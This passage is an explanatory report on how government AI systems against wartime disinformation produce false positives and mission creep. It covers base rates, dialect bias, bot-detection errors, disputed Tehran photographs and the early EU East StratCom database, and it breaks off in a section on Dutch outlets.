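# Error and mission creep in government AI systems against wartime disinformation

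## What governments built, and how error differs from mission creep

Government systems against wartime disinformation combine software, analysts and legal powers. States use them to find online posts they regard as false or hostile, and then to answer the posts, ask platforms to remove them, block access to them or prosecute the people who wrote them. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive, while misinformation is such content spread without that intent. European officials also use a wider term, foreign information manipulation, for deceptive and often coordinated influence activity by a foreign state, which need not involve a false statement. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), defines it as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour". Much of what European units look for is therefore lawful, and a government that wants it removed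 has to rely on a platform's own rules or pass a new law.

Warring states have always tried to control information, but after 2014 the number of permanent offices with software for the job grew. The European External Action Service has worked to counter disinformation since 2015, and in 2025 it opened a "situational awareness hub" to turn analysis into faster action. In October, EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), a newsletter for people in the field, listed new national centres in Poland and Britain, a planned one in Austria, and a French "information strike force" to protect the reputation of French companies abroad.

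### Why governments look for hostile posts

The case for detection is serious. *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression during armed conflicts* (Khan, 2022), a report by the United Nations special rapporteur on free expression, described how false information about the location of fighting or of safe areas leads civilians to make dangerous decisions. People trying to escape Mariupol in 2022 depended on reliable information about the humanitarian corridors. In Ethiopia, activists used Facebook to incite killings and the displacement of other ethnic groups. Campaigns in Ukraine, Syria and the Palestinian territories accused aid organisations of taking sides or of having links with armed groups. Such accusations can make people refuse help and put aid workers at risk.

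Hostile campaigns are also numerous. The EEAS detected 540 incidents in 2025, involving 10,500 social media channels and websites, with Ukraine as the main target. It attributed 29 percent of the incidents to Russia and 6 percent to China. One in four involved AI tools. This matters to the case for automating the defence because, as The Cairo Review's *The War over Wartime Narratives* points out, AI agents can flood a crisis with coordinated stories faster than fact-checkers and moderators can respond.

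Khan reported that Ethiopian authorities restricted or blocked the work of aid organisations, accusing them of spreading disinformation, when they published information that did not suit the government. Khan argued that diverse and verifiable sources of information are usually a better remedy for disinformation than legal restriction.

### From post to consequence

The chain begins with collection, when officials or a company they hire decide which words, hashtags, outlets or accounts to follow. In *RESIST 3*, a handbook for British government communicators, Pamment advises that monitoring hashtags, keywords and media outlets is often more appropriate than monitoring individuals, given British surveillance and data protection law. When they collect by keyword, the system misses campaigns that use unlisted words and picks up ordinary citizens who happen to use a listed one.

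Software then sorts the incoming posts. The simplest method is a keyword rule, which flags every post containing a listed term, whether the writer asserts a claim, mocks it or denies it. Engineers can instead train a classifier on posts that people have labelled. The classifier then scores how likely each new post is to belong to a category such as "false claim about the army". Someone has to choose the score above which the system flags a post or takes action. Lowering this threshold catches more hostile posts but also more innocent ones.

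Other tools compare posts with each other. Clustering software groups messages with similar wording or meaning, so an analyst can judge a few hundred variants of one rumour at once, but a wrong judgement then applies to every post in the group. Tools for finding coordinated accounts rely less on what posts claim than on how accounts behave. Signs of coordination include identical texts, simultaneous posting and a profile that does not fit the account's activity. Pamment lists signs like these and warns that many also occur in legitimate debate. Trade union members who all post the same slogan at noon, for example, would show the first two. Pamment therefore advises that only an accumulation of signs, read in context, should prompt investigation.

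A human analyst comes next, at least in theory. In the handbook, Pamment tells British officials not to treat a plain statement of opinion as misinformation or disinformation, though an opinion that rests on verifiably false information "may be worth investigating further". Pamment writes that domestic misinformation and foreign operations are distinct on paper but hard to tell apart in practice, and an official looking at a questionable post will often not know whether its author is a hostile state or an ordinary citizen. The analyst condenses the findings into a page or two on who is acting, how, with what content, how widely and to what effect. The intended readers include special advisers and senior leaders.

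The response depends on the country and the moment. The government may do nothing, or publish a correction, which is the kind of response the British handbook favours. It may also ask a platform to review or remove content, often under the platform's own rules and without a court order. This is called a referral. Britain made referrals in the summer of 2024, after false claims about the attacker in a fatal stabbing in Southport helped to set off unrest in ten cities within five days. According to Pamment, officials referred posts that they judged likely to violate the platforms' terms of service. That was a domestic emergency, but wartime referrals work similarly.

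A government with fewer constraints can issue orders. Khan recounts that in 2022 Russian authorities asked Meta to take down posts about the war in Ukraine, then blocked Facebook and Instagram after Meta did not comply. Russia also made it a serious crime to publish news of the war that differed from the official version. Smaller states also prosecute such reporting. Kyrgyzstan charged an independent outlet with war propaganda over an article that differed from the official account of the country's border conflict with Tajikistan.

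The automated step in this chain may be run by a ministry, an analytics company or a platform. When a ministry buys monitoring from an analytics company, the officials who act on a flag may not know how the company chose its threshold. Often the program that decides the outcome belongs to the platform. Radsch (2022) explained in *Artificial Intelligence and Disinformation* that social media companies depend on AI to enforce their terms of service, sometimes with filters that stop a post before anyone sees it, and that these systems work better in some languages than in others. Facebook introduced review in Azeri only in 2020. A referral about posts in such a language may be handled by the company's weakest systems.

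Responsibility depends on the arrangement. A ministry that orders a removal based on its own classifier is responsible for the result. When a platform removes a post after a referral, the ministry can truthfully reply that it ordered nothing, and the company can reply that it applied its own rules. The state may still be responsible under international law. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), the leading interpretation of the treaty right to free expression, holds states responsible for all their public authorities and, in some circumstances, for semi-state bodies. It also requires states to protect people against private acts that impair free expression. It is less clear how far these duties apply to informal requests to foreign companies.

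### Error, mission creep and intended repression

Three invented cases show what can go wrong. In the first, a country under invasion builds a system to find forged evacuation notices that send families towards the shelling. A resident photographs one of the forgeries and posts it with a warning that it is fake. The classifier detects the notice but not the warning, and the platform takes the post down. This is an error because the system's own rules exempt warnings. The flag is a false positive, and the removal is over-enforcement, meaning a removal or penalty that the stated rules do not justify.

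A year later the ministry has the same system look for complaints about conscription offices as well. The software finds them reliably and rarely picks up anything else, so by technical measures it may have improved. The problem here is mission creep, the extension of a system to targets, topics or uses beyond those for which the government set it up or publicly justified it.

In a neighbouring country, a law makes it a crime to publish any casualty figure that does not come from the defence ministry. Software finds a post by a woman who writes that her son's unit lost forty men, and the police arrest her. Her figure is correct, but the software found the kind of post it was designed to find, so the repression is intended.

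Error and mission creep need different remedies. Better training data, a higher threshold or a quick appeal would have helped the resident with the forged notice. Those changes would not help the people who complained about conscription, who need a written limit on the system's purpose and someone outside the ministry able to enforce it. A more accurate classifier would put the woman with the casualty figure in more danger.

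Real cases are seldom so clear. A vague rule makes error hard to prove, because almost any flag falls within it. British officials, for example, also use the category of malinformation, which Pamment defines as truthful information twisted to mislead. A writer accused of it cannot rebut the accusation by showing that the facts are right. Vague purposes hide mission creep in the same way. One of the handbook's sample risk tables lists false rumours of bank failures, spread by hostile states, beside false rumours about social housing, where the likely actors are "local community groups with specific grievances" and "local political activists attempting to build support". The table is a template, not evidence that anyone monitored such groups, but it shows how easily one method can extend from a foreign intelligence service to a dispute over council housing, which the handbook itself rates as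 having a low impact on national security.

According to EU DisinfoLab, the head of Poland's new centre regards two domestic targets as dangers to state security: Grzegorz Braun, a far-right politician, and Kamraty, a pro-Russian movement. Whether attention to them would count as mission creep depends on what the centre's founding documents allow. In Britain, there are already calls for the government to state what its new centre will and will not do. Without such a statement, critics will have no baseline for showing later that the centre has gone beyond its original remit.

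### The legal test for restricting speech

Most states have accepted a common standard in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty on civil liberties. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds, and its paragraph 3 sets the conditions under which a state may restrict that freedom.

The first condition is legality. The UN Human Rights Committee requires a law that is public, is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and does not give officials unfettered discretion. The restriction must also serve one of a closed list of legitimate aims: protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. Finally, it must be necessary and proportionate, which means it must be the least intrusive measure that would achieve its aim. The state bears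 the burden of proof and must show "in specific and individualized fashion the precise nature of the threat", and a direct and immediate connection between the threat and the words it wants to restrict.

Automated detection is poorly suited to meeting this last demand. A classifier's score measures how closely a post resembles other posts, not whether this post, by this author, endangers anyone. Khan stresses that falsity is not in itself a sufficient ground for restriction, so even when a post is correctly found to be false, somebody still has to argue that it is harmful. A system that acts on the score alone omits that argument for every post.

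The test also covers more than error. The Committee says officials may apply a restriction only for the purpose for which the law prescribed it. This is close to a legal definition of the limit that mission creep violates. The Committee also says that punishing a journalist or an outlet solely for criticizing the government can never count as necessary, and that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army. A law like the one in the invented casualty case would therefore fail the test no matter how well the software worked.

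In wartime, a state may be able to loosen these rules through derogation, a temporary suspension of some treaty obligations. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) requires that the emergency threaten the life of the nation, which not every armed conflict does, and that the state officially proclaim it. Each measure must be limited to what the situation strictly requires in duration, territory and subject matter, and must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, language or religion. People whose rights the state violates are still entitled to an effective remedy. The state must immediately notify the other parties to the treaty of what it has suspended and why. It may not suspend freedom of opinion, though it may suspend freedom of expression.

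Ukraine has followed the notification procedure since the full-scale Russian invasion of February 2022. Its notice of April 2024, in the United Nations' *Pacte international relatif aux droits civils et politiques* (2024), kept the derogation from Article 19 and four other articles and lifted it for nine. European Pravda's *Ukraine amends suspension of protection of certain rights under Council of Europe* (2024) reported a parallel letter suspending the free expression article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Ukraine has sent further notices as it has extended martial law, 90 days at a time; Verdragenbank's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, includes one dated 3 August 2026. These notices make the suspension visible, but the government must still show separately that blocking a particular channel or deleting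 a particular post met the test of strict necessity.

### Where the evidence comes from

Outsiders learn about these systems mostly through files leaked by employees, information requests from journalists or campaigners, and lawsuits that compel governments to hand over emails. In a few cases, an auditor or parliamentary committee gains access. The UN Human Rights Committee reads Article 19 as including a right of access to records held by public bodies, and adds that individuals should be able to find out what personal data automatic files hold about them and for what purpose. National security exemptions remove much of that right for these systems. Information from the platforms is little easier to get. EU DisinfoLab noted in October 2026 that slow regulators and resistance from the companies had stalled requests for platform data made under EU law by the research group AlgorithmWatch.

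Published error rates for state systems are also rare for more ordinary reasons. To calculate one, an independent reviewer has to judge a sample of flagged posts against the system's rules, then check unflagged posts for what the system missed. That costs money and could embarrass the agency that pays for it. It also requires agreement on what was true at the time, which is hard to reach in the middle of a battle. When a platform removes the posts, the agency may never learn which of its referrals were mistaken. Agencies publish detections instead. The EEAS warns that its figures come from a selective sample and that it does not monitor all regions or languages, but its count of 540 incidents does not show how many innocent accounts came under suspicion.

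The known cases are therefore a skewed sample. They come disproportionately from countries with information laws, independent courts and a press able to use them, so Britain and the United States are better documented than states that jail people for a post. Within any country, the mistakes that surface tend to involve politicians, journalists and organisations with lawyers. Someone with two hundred followers whose post vanishes will usually not know that a government was involved. Secrecy also hides successes, since an agency that stops a real operation may not want to explain how. So the number of documented abuses cannot be used as an error rate, and a country may have no documented abuses because nobody was able to look for them.

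## Why automated detection makes more mistakes in wartime

Governments rarely publish error rates for these systems, but a hypothetical example shows how a low false positive rate can still produce mostly wrong flags. Suppose a ministry scans 10 million posts, of which 10,000 are disinformation, a base rate of 0.1 percent. Its classifier has a recall of 90 percent, so it finds 9,000 of them. Its false positive rate is 1 percent, so it also wrongly flags 99,900 of the 9,990,000 posts that are not disinformation. Only 9,000 of the 108,900 flags are right, a precision of 8.3 percent.

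The company that sold this classifier could truthfully call it 99 percent accurate. But a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9 percent accurate, because only one post in 1,000 should be flagged. A buyer can learn almost nothing from an accuracy figure when the posts being sought are this rare.

Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumptions | Posts scanned | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
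|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 million | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8.3% |
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 10 million | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| Lower threshold: recall 97%, false positive rate 3% | 10 million | 9,700 | 299,700 | 3.1% |
| Base rate of 1% | 10 million | 90,000 | 99,000 | 48% |
| Minority dialect, false positive rate of 3% | 500,000 | 450 | 14,985 | 2.9% |

Even after a tenfold cut in the false positive rate, more than half of the flags are wrong. A higher base rate helps about as much. If an enemy floods a network with false stories, precision rises even though the classifier has not improved. But the false positive rate seldom stays at the level developers measured. They usually test on older material from calmer periods, and several features of war push the rate up.

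In the dialect example, the base rate and recall stay the same but the false positive rate triples. If those 500,000 posts are part of the 10 million, their writers produce 5 percent of the posts and receive about 14 percent of the wrong flags. The precision of the whole system falls only from 8.3 to 7.6 percent, so a ministry that watches the overall figure would hardly notice.

### Thresholds and overloaded reviewers

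After an attack, officials may lower the threshold for flagging posts because they fear missing disinformation. In the example, this catches 700 more pieces of disinformation but adds 199,800 wrong flags, or about 285 for each extra piece caught. Whether that is worth it depends on what happens to flagged posts. If analysts review them, the wrong flags take up the analysts' time, but if the system removes posts automatically, it takes down nearly 200,000 more posts that are not disinformation.

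A strict threshold also makes software miss real matches. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) used software to recognise copies of the same image in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, a study of tweets about the war in Gaza. They labelled 618 pairs of images by hand and chose a cautious cut-off. At that setting, 98 percent of the matches were real copies, but the software found only 64 percent of the exact duplicates.

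Analysts then have to review the flags. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that more than 400 fact-checking organisations worldwide complete only about 110,000 checks a year between them. The ministry's single scan produced almost as many flags. A quick review takes less time than a full fact-check, but even if 100 analysts each judged 140 posts a day, they would need nearly eight days to clear the queue. If the 10 million posts were one day's intake, the backlog would grow by about 95,000 flags every day. Meanwhile, false information can receive 95 percent of its eventual views within 24 hours.

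When the software flags more posts than staff can review, managers have four options, none of them good. They can raise the threshold for flagging until staff can keep up, but then the amount of disinformation that gets through depends on the staffing budget. They can allow only a few seconds per post, but tired reviewers may then approve whatever the software suggests. They can let the software act without human review. Or they can review only the posts with the highest scores, which works if wrong flags tend to have low scores, but the research on dialects shows that they often do not.

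### Facts that nobody has settled

To train or test a classifier, someone has to label posts as true or false, but during a battle the correct label is often "unknown". On 17 October 2023 an explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City killed many civilians. Within hours people were making conflicting claims about who had caused it, and independent investigations still disagree. When Elmas and colleagues looked for misleading posts, they included those blaming Israel for the explosion, because their definition covered "factually contested" claims as well as false ones. Six of the 12 posts they identified as misleading concerned the hospital.

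Researchers can state such a definition openly, and readers can disagree with it. If a ministry trained a classifier on the same labels, it would flag one answer to an open question, and the official who receives the flag may see only the word "misleading".

Labels also go out of date. A false post saying that a bridge is down can become true the next day if a shell hits the bridge. Some newer tests allow for this. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a benchmark built around misleading information from Japanese social media, ties each label to a stated date. *LiveFact* (2026) limits a model to the evidence available three days before a headline, then on the day, then three days afterwards. These methods make testing fairer, but detectors still lack evidence that has not yet emerged.

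Someone must choose which sources a detection system should trust. The Japanese benchmark accepts evidence only from a fixed list of accountable websites, which is sensible because its makers have no stake in the answers. A ministry at war would be tempted to put its own press office at the top of the list. The classifier would then measure how far a post departs from the official account. If the army denied losing a town, the classifier would label a resident's genuine video of enemy soldiers in the main square "false". Testing would not reveal the problem if the training and test labels both came from the press office, because the classifier could score well by repeating the office's mistakes.

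Language models have a further difficulty with new events because developers train them on text that ends at a certain date. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) notes that a model's stored knowledge of anything later is, by definition, outdated or missing. Models would do less harm if their answers disclosed this limit, but in *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking in Chinese, answers mentioned the cut-off date less than 30 percent of the time on average. Many models answered questions about breaking news with made-up details in the style of a news report. One model, Yi-large, mentioned its cut-off date more than 95 percent of the time, so developers can train models to do better.

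The usual remedy is to let the model search for current information, which helps a great deal when reliable reports exist. In the first hours of an attack, however, the search is likely to return contradictory reports. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites 2025 work in which leading models noticed conflicting information only somewhat more than half the time. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a set of more than 10 million pieces of misinformation and found that models could often recognise it, but a change in its style or a conflict with what they had learned could still mislead them.

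### Matching a narrative instead of testing a claim

Because checking a claim takes time and evidence, many detectors analyze the writing instead. *FakeSpotter* (2026) scores a text on 19 features of its language, storytelling, logic and reasoning. Given one piece of misinformation and one ordinary text, it scores the misinformation higher about 83 to 86% of the time. This approach is reasonable because propagandists can change their vocabulary faster than their habits of argument. But the score reflects how a text is written, so a truthful eyewitness who writes in a panic, blames someone and leaves out the context may produce the same features as misinformation.

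*Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes a set of tools for German news and social media that avoid labeling text "fake" or "real". The classifiers look for signs that often accompany disinformation or manipulation, and users combine the results themselves. This is more honest than giving a verdict, but an official must still decide what to make of a list of suspicious signs. That decision is harder in wartime, when many true posts are emotional and partisan.

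The same thing happens when a system searches for a known enemy narrative. Suppose hostile accounts keep claiming that the army has run out of shells. A classifier trained on their posts will also flag a post from a mother who says her son's battery has none, and one from a journalist investigating the shortage. Both posts are close to the narrative in meaning, but that similarity doesn't show whether the claim is true.

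Large language models can follow a written definition, so they ought to distinguish discussion of a topic from an offence better than older classifiers do, but the gain depends on the definition. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested models on sexism in Arabic posts and found that GPT-5.6 Terra could wrongly flag religious discussion of modesty and neutral debate about gender roles. A broader definition of sexism produced more false positives. Although the study was not about war, the same mechanism applies to wartime disinformation. An official who changes the instruction from "false claims about evacuation routes" to "content that undermines morale" makes the system flag more posts, just as lowering its threshold would.

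*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* found that language models were much less reliable on factual statements than on opinions, and also less reliable on claims in underrepresented languages, which are the claims a wartime system most needs to judge correctly.

### Dialects and small languages

According to *MULTIDISIN Policy Report*, only about a hundred of the world's 7,000 or more living languages have a meaningful presence in the data used to train AI systems. Wars are often fought where people speak one of the other languages or a regional form of a major one. Automated detection can then miss disinformation and wrongly flag other content. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that existing safety classifiers did not reliably detect misinformation outside well-resourced settings.

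Researchers first documented the danger of wrong flags in systems for detecting abuse. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) summarises two 2019 studies in which such systems associated African American English with higher toxicity. For disinformation, *DIA-HARM* (2026), by Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, is the broadest test so far. They used a program with 189 grammatical rules to rewrite nine existing collections of true and false claims from standard American English into 50 English dialects, including Nigerian, Jamaican and Appalachian, and ran 16 detectors on the results. Changing the dialect does not change whether a claim is true, so a sound detector should give the same verdict on both versions.

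Researchers traced 31,189 errors to dialect, of which 27,020 were false positives and 4,169 were misses. Tweets made up a third of the test data but 71.7 percent of the false positives. For language models with no special training for the task, the false positive rate on dialect rose by an average of 8.3 percentage points. In 81.4 percent of the false positives, the detector's confidence was above 95 percent. A ministry would therefore keep most of these errors even if it raised the threshold modestly or sent only its highest-scoring flags to reviewers.

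The type of error depended on the training data. Detectors trained only on standard English tended to miss human-written disinformation in 33 of the 50 dialects. When Lucas and colleagues trained detectors on dialect text alone, the detectors tended towards false positives in 43 dialects. When the training data also included standard English, they did so in all 50, though one older design accounted for much of that result. Some models still became far better overall, so a detector's average score can rise even as it wrongly flags more text from a particular community.

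There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, the language models in the main comparison had at most 8 billion parameters, so they are much weaker than the models a government can rent in late 2026. Second, a program generated the dialect text. Lucas and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because real dialects also differ in vocabulary and style. They may be right, but the program turned "Our democracy is" into "Our democracys are", which looks more like a typing error than a dialect. Detectors could make more mistakes on such text than on text by real speakers.

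Work on German suggests that odd spelling is only part of the explanation. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared models' reactions to dialect and to standard German with artificial errors added. The models associated the dialect more strongly with traits such as "careless" and "rural". Models also understand some dialects less well. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), accuracy fell by 5 to 20 percentage points when researchers put questions the models could otherwise answer into Singaporean or African American English.

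Arabic matters more than any of these for recent wars. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write and label 24,051 prompts in standard Arabic and five dialects, a mixture that Meta's Arabic classifiers also have to handle. The systems tested had to separate safe from unsafe chatbot requests, so the results show how well models handle dialect, not how well they detect disinformation. The best system had an overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.95 out of 1. It scored 0.97 for Palestinian Arabic but only 0.85 for Moroccan, a weakness that is not visible in the overall score.

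Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that Moroccan Arabic scored poorly because its vocabulary is more distant and it had less training data. The amount of training data cannot fully explain the result, since Algerian Arabic had fewer than half as many examples and scored 0.95. A government therefore cannot tell which dialects are safe by counting training examples and has to test each one.

### When people look like bots

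Counting bots became popular with researchers and journalists after 2016. Most studies used Botometer, a program that rates how much a Twitter account resembles known automated accounts. Researchers choose the score at which an account counts as a bot, and the share of bots they find depends on that choice. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) notes that earlier studies used cut-offs from 2.5 to 4 on a five-point scale, and that the common choice of 2.5 raises the risk of false positives.

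Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, tested Botometer on accounts known to belong to real people. At the usual cut-off in April 2018, it classed 47 percent of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. In 2019 it misclassified 17.7 percent of Reuters journalists and 35.9 percent of the staff of the German news agency dpa. By then, the figure for Congress had fallen to 0.4 percent, possibly because the developers had added its members to the training data as examples of humans, which would have fixed the problem only for them. The program also missed many real bots, including 60.7 percent of those in one public collection.

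Gallwitz and Kreil then repeated a study that had classed 9.9 percent of the followers of German political parties as bots during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same cut-off in 2019, they got 51.8 percent. They inspected 109 of these accounts by hand and found no social bots, meaning automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. They found none in the other samples they examined either. Their explanation is that a researcher can set the cut-off correctly only by already knowing roughly how common bots are, which is what the study is supposed to discover.

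Bot detection sometimes works better. *The Botization of Science?* (2023) checked 270 flagged accounts that shared scientific work and found that 219 were automated. The higher accuracy is probably due to bots being more common in this group, where many accounts exist only to post links to new papers, and to a looser definition that includes harmless automation. A government looking for covert foreign accounts among angry citizens is in a situation closer to the German case.

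Some researchers now build in safeguards. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026), a study of protest, counted an account as a bot only if Botometer and at least one other model agreed, and kept a separate category for "unknown". A state system could easily adopt both rules, though it would then miss some bots.

Software that looks for coordination has a different weakness, because sincere campaigners also coordinate their posts, like the trade union members with their noon slogan. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers have had only limited success in distinguishing such groups from fake campaigns.

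*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) tested a classifier trained on ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states, with British members of parliament, members of Congress, academics and random users for comparison. The classifier's F1 score was 0.98 on new activity from campaigns in its training data but fell to 0.71 on campaigns outside that data, mainly because of false positives. A new war is likely to bring new campaigns, so the lower score is the better guide to wartime performance.

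In the Gaza study, Elmas and colleagues searched 4.5 million tweets, mostly from October to December 2023, and kept only the most similar one in every 100,000 pairs of accounts. Even this strict filter flagged a mixed set of 541 accounts in 11 groups. The accounts in one group had all posted the same appeal for a ceasefire, which the Friends Committee on National Legislation, the Quakers' lobbying organisation in Washington, had written and promoted under its own name. The researchers suspect that a network of automated accounts may have helped to spread the appeal, but they could not confirm this.

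Widely shared misleading claims were concentrated in three of the 11 groups. Most of the others were engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. In simulations, removing the accounts that spread the most misleading posts worked well, but removing the most active amplifiers in general did not. Coordination helped identify groups to examine, but someone still had to read their posts.

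Comparing state-run accounts with ordinary users can change a finding completely. An earlier study had reported that 13 states were coordinating their influence campaigns with each other. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) compared 26 campaigns with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. In 197 tests, they found no statistically significant sign that any two states were working together. For instance, accounts run by Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had seemed suspiciously close to Qatari ones, but they had no more contact than chance would explain.

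Many published tests of bot detectors make the task too easy by comparing bots with random users. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends using real people who post as often as bots do. It also warns about systems that learn from their own output. If a detector wrongly flags members of a minority and engineers add those flags to the training data, the next version has more mislabeled examples counting against the same people.

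### The Tehran photographs

Two disputes from the 2026 war between Iran, Israel and the United States show that detecting AI-made images is harder than it looks, even though a camera either took a picture or did not. Private users made both accusations, and no government is known to have ordered them.

On 1 March 2026 a strike hit the area around Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran. Erfan Kouchari photographed the victims for the Student News Network, an Iranian state-affiliated outlet, and the *Guardian* and the *Telegraph* were among those that published the pictures. A user on X who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted "heatmaps" of the photographs, along with answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT, and declared the images very probably AI-generated. In image forensics, a heatmap uses colour to mark the areas that a program flags as irregular. *How AI Content Detection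 is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reported that these heatmaps seem to have been fabricated. One specialist consulted for the paper noticed that the legend read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense, and thought that AI had generated the heatmaps.

Kouchari answered by posting the original and edited versions side by side. The people and their positions were the same, but the edited versions were heavily processed. Better evidence already existed, because a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position.

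The other dispute began on 9 March, when the *New York Times* published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would be supreme leader. In a thread that had more than 600,000 views, an X account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute said the picture was fabricated and offered an error level analysis as proof. In this technique, which is a real one, the analyst saves a compressed image again and measures how much each part changes, since a pasted-in area may have a different compression history and stand out. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including parts of the app's interface, and taking a screenshot creates compression marks unrelated to the original photograph. The newspaper replied that the analysis misrepresented normal compression.

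Neither case gives an error rate for any detector. In one the evidence was apparently invented, and in the other somebody misused a tool. A government monitoring unit can easily repeat the second mistake. It collects images from social media that have been screenshotted, filtered and repeatedly compressed, and it seldom has the photographer's file. News photographers also use editing software with AI features, so a detector may correctly find traces of AI in a picture of a real event. The detector's coloured map looks persuasive in a one-page briefing to a minister who has never used the tool.

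A government at war may also want a particular answer from a detection tool. In February 2026, US strikes hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and the Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of the children's graves, some opposition accounts in the diaspora called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that later checks confirmed the photograph was authentic. An official on either side of such a war has a reason to accept a convenient result without testing it again.

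Visual clues can mislead, much as dialect does. Bluesky users accused Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man in Gaza who was raising money for food, of being an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. Misspelled English is common on cheap textiles. Authentic footage can mislead too. Alimardani and Rigot also describe a promotional video of Palestinians cheering at an aid site in Rafah in 2025. Social media users called it AI-generated, but a forensic expert found no sign of that. The footage was real but gave a deceptive impression of the aid operation.

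### What newer models improve

Some older results no longer describe the best tools. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which one detector flagged nearly 98 percent of English essays by Chinese students as AI-written. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) ran a current detector on the same data and found a much smaller bias. None of the detectors it tested on Czech text was systematically biased against non-native writers.

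Some false alarms from detectors of AI-written text come from where the threshold is set. In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), a detector at its default setting flagged 46.5 percent of human-written texts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. When the researchers set it to catch 90 percent of AI-written text, it flagged none of them. But with a threshold adjusted to informal writing, the four strongest of eight detectors wrongly flagged between 71 and 98 percent of formal essays by native speakers. Aid organisations and human rights groups tend to write in formal prose, so a ministry that used such a threshold and treated machine-written text as a sign of a hostile campaign might suspect them instead of informal writers.

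*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) predicted that a model called Jev would be overconfident about Indian English. Instead, Jev was the best of 22 models at matching its confidence to its accuracy, with an error of 0.063 against 0.181 for the next best. With well-calibrated confidence, a system could send doubtful posts to a person and leave the rest. The test covered 266 items in one dialect, so it does not overturn the broader findings, but it shows that the dialect penalty is avoidable.

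Training a model for the particular task also helps. In the Arabic study, a fine-tuned model scored 0.95, while small general models given examples scored between 0.70 and 0.74. In the English dialect study, a multilingual model trained on one dialect and tested on another averaged an F1 score of 97.2 percent, and its average barely varied.

Large models can also do useful work on material about war. Elmas and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the 191 posts that coordinated accounts had shared most, and it marked 12 as misleading. One of the researchers checked those 12 against outside fact-checks and kept all of them. The researchers do not report a similar check of the other 179, so the number of misleading posts the model missed is unknown. The model also judged these posts from 2023 long after journalists and investigators had examined the events, an advantage that no wartime system has.

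Combining methods may bring larger gains than replacing one with another. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, used data from a five-day experiment on a private social network where bots learned to avoid detection. People's reports and AI predictions together identified bots better than either did alone. Native English speakers identified bots better than non-native speakers, with F1 scores of 0.516 and 0.153, although only 86 participants were active and the difference may partly reflect knowledge of American politics. A ministry may gain little from reviewers who do not know the local dialect.

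Suppose the ministry in the opening example sends its 108,900 flags to a stronger model, which rejects 95 percent of the wrong ones and keeps 95 percent of the right ones. That leaves 8,550 right flags and 4,995 wrong ones, a precision of 63 percent, and 100 analysts could clear the queue in a day. This would be a large improvement, but it assumes that the second model does not repeat the first one's mistakes. That assumption is reasonable when the first model has misread a joke or an unfamiliar phrase, but much less so when both models judge posts against the same false ministry statement. Only checking a sample of posts against independent evidence would expose that error.

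## The first European Union and United States units, from 2015

The first permanent European unit against Russian disinformation relied on volunteers instead of classifiers but made some of the same mistakes. In 2015, the year after Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine, the European Union set up the East StratCom Task Force inside its diplomatic service. The team's best-known product is EUvsDisinfo, a website with a public database of items the team considers pro-Kremlin disinformation. The task force could not remove anything, but each entry attached an official label to an article and linked to the outlet that had published it.

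By March 2018 the database held more than 3,500 examples in at least 18 languages, according to European Interest, which cited the *Financial Times*. The task force had 14 people, only three of whom worked full time on the database, according to *Europe want to crack down on fake news* (2018). Volunteers across Europe, many of them from non-governmental groups, found and submitted the articles.

### Three Dutch articles

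Three of the entries concerned Dutch media outlets, the regional newspaper *De Gelderlander*, the provocative blog GeenStijl, and the news and comment site The Post Online. Ukrainian activists who spoke no Dutch had submitted all three articles. A spokeswoman for the diplomatic service later conceded that some things "did get lost in translation".

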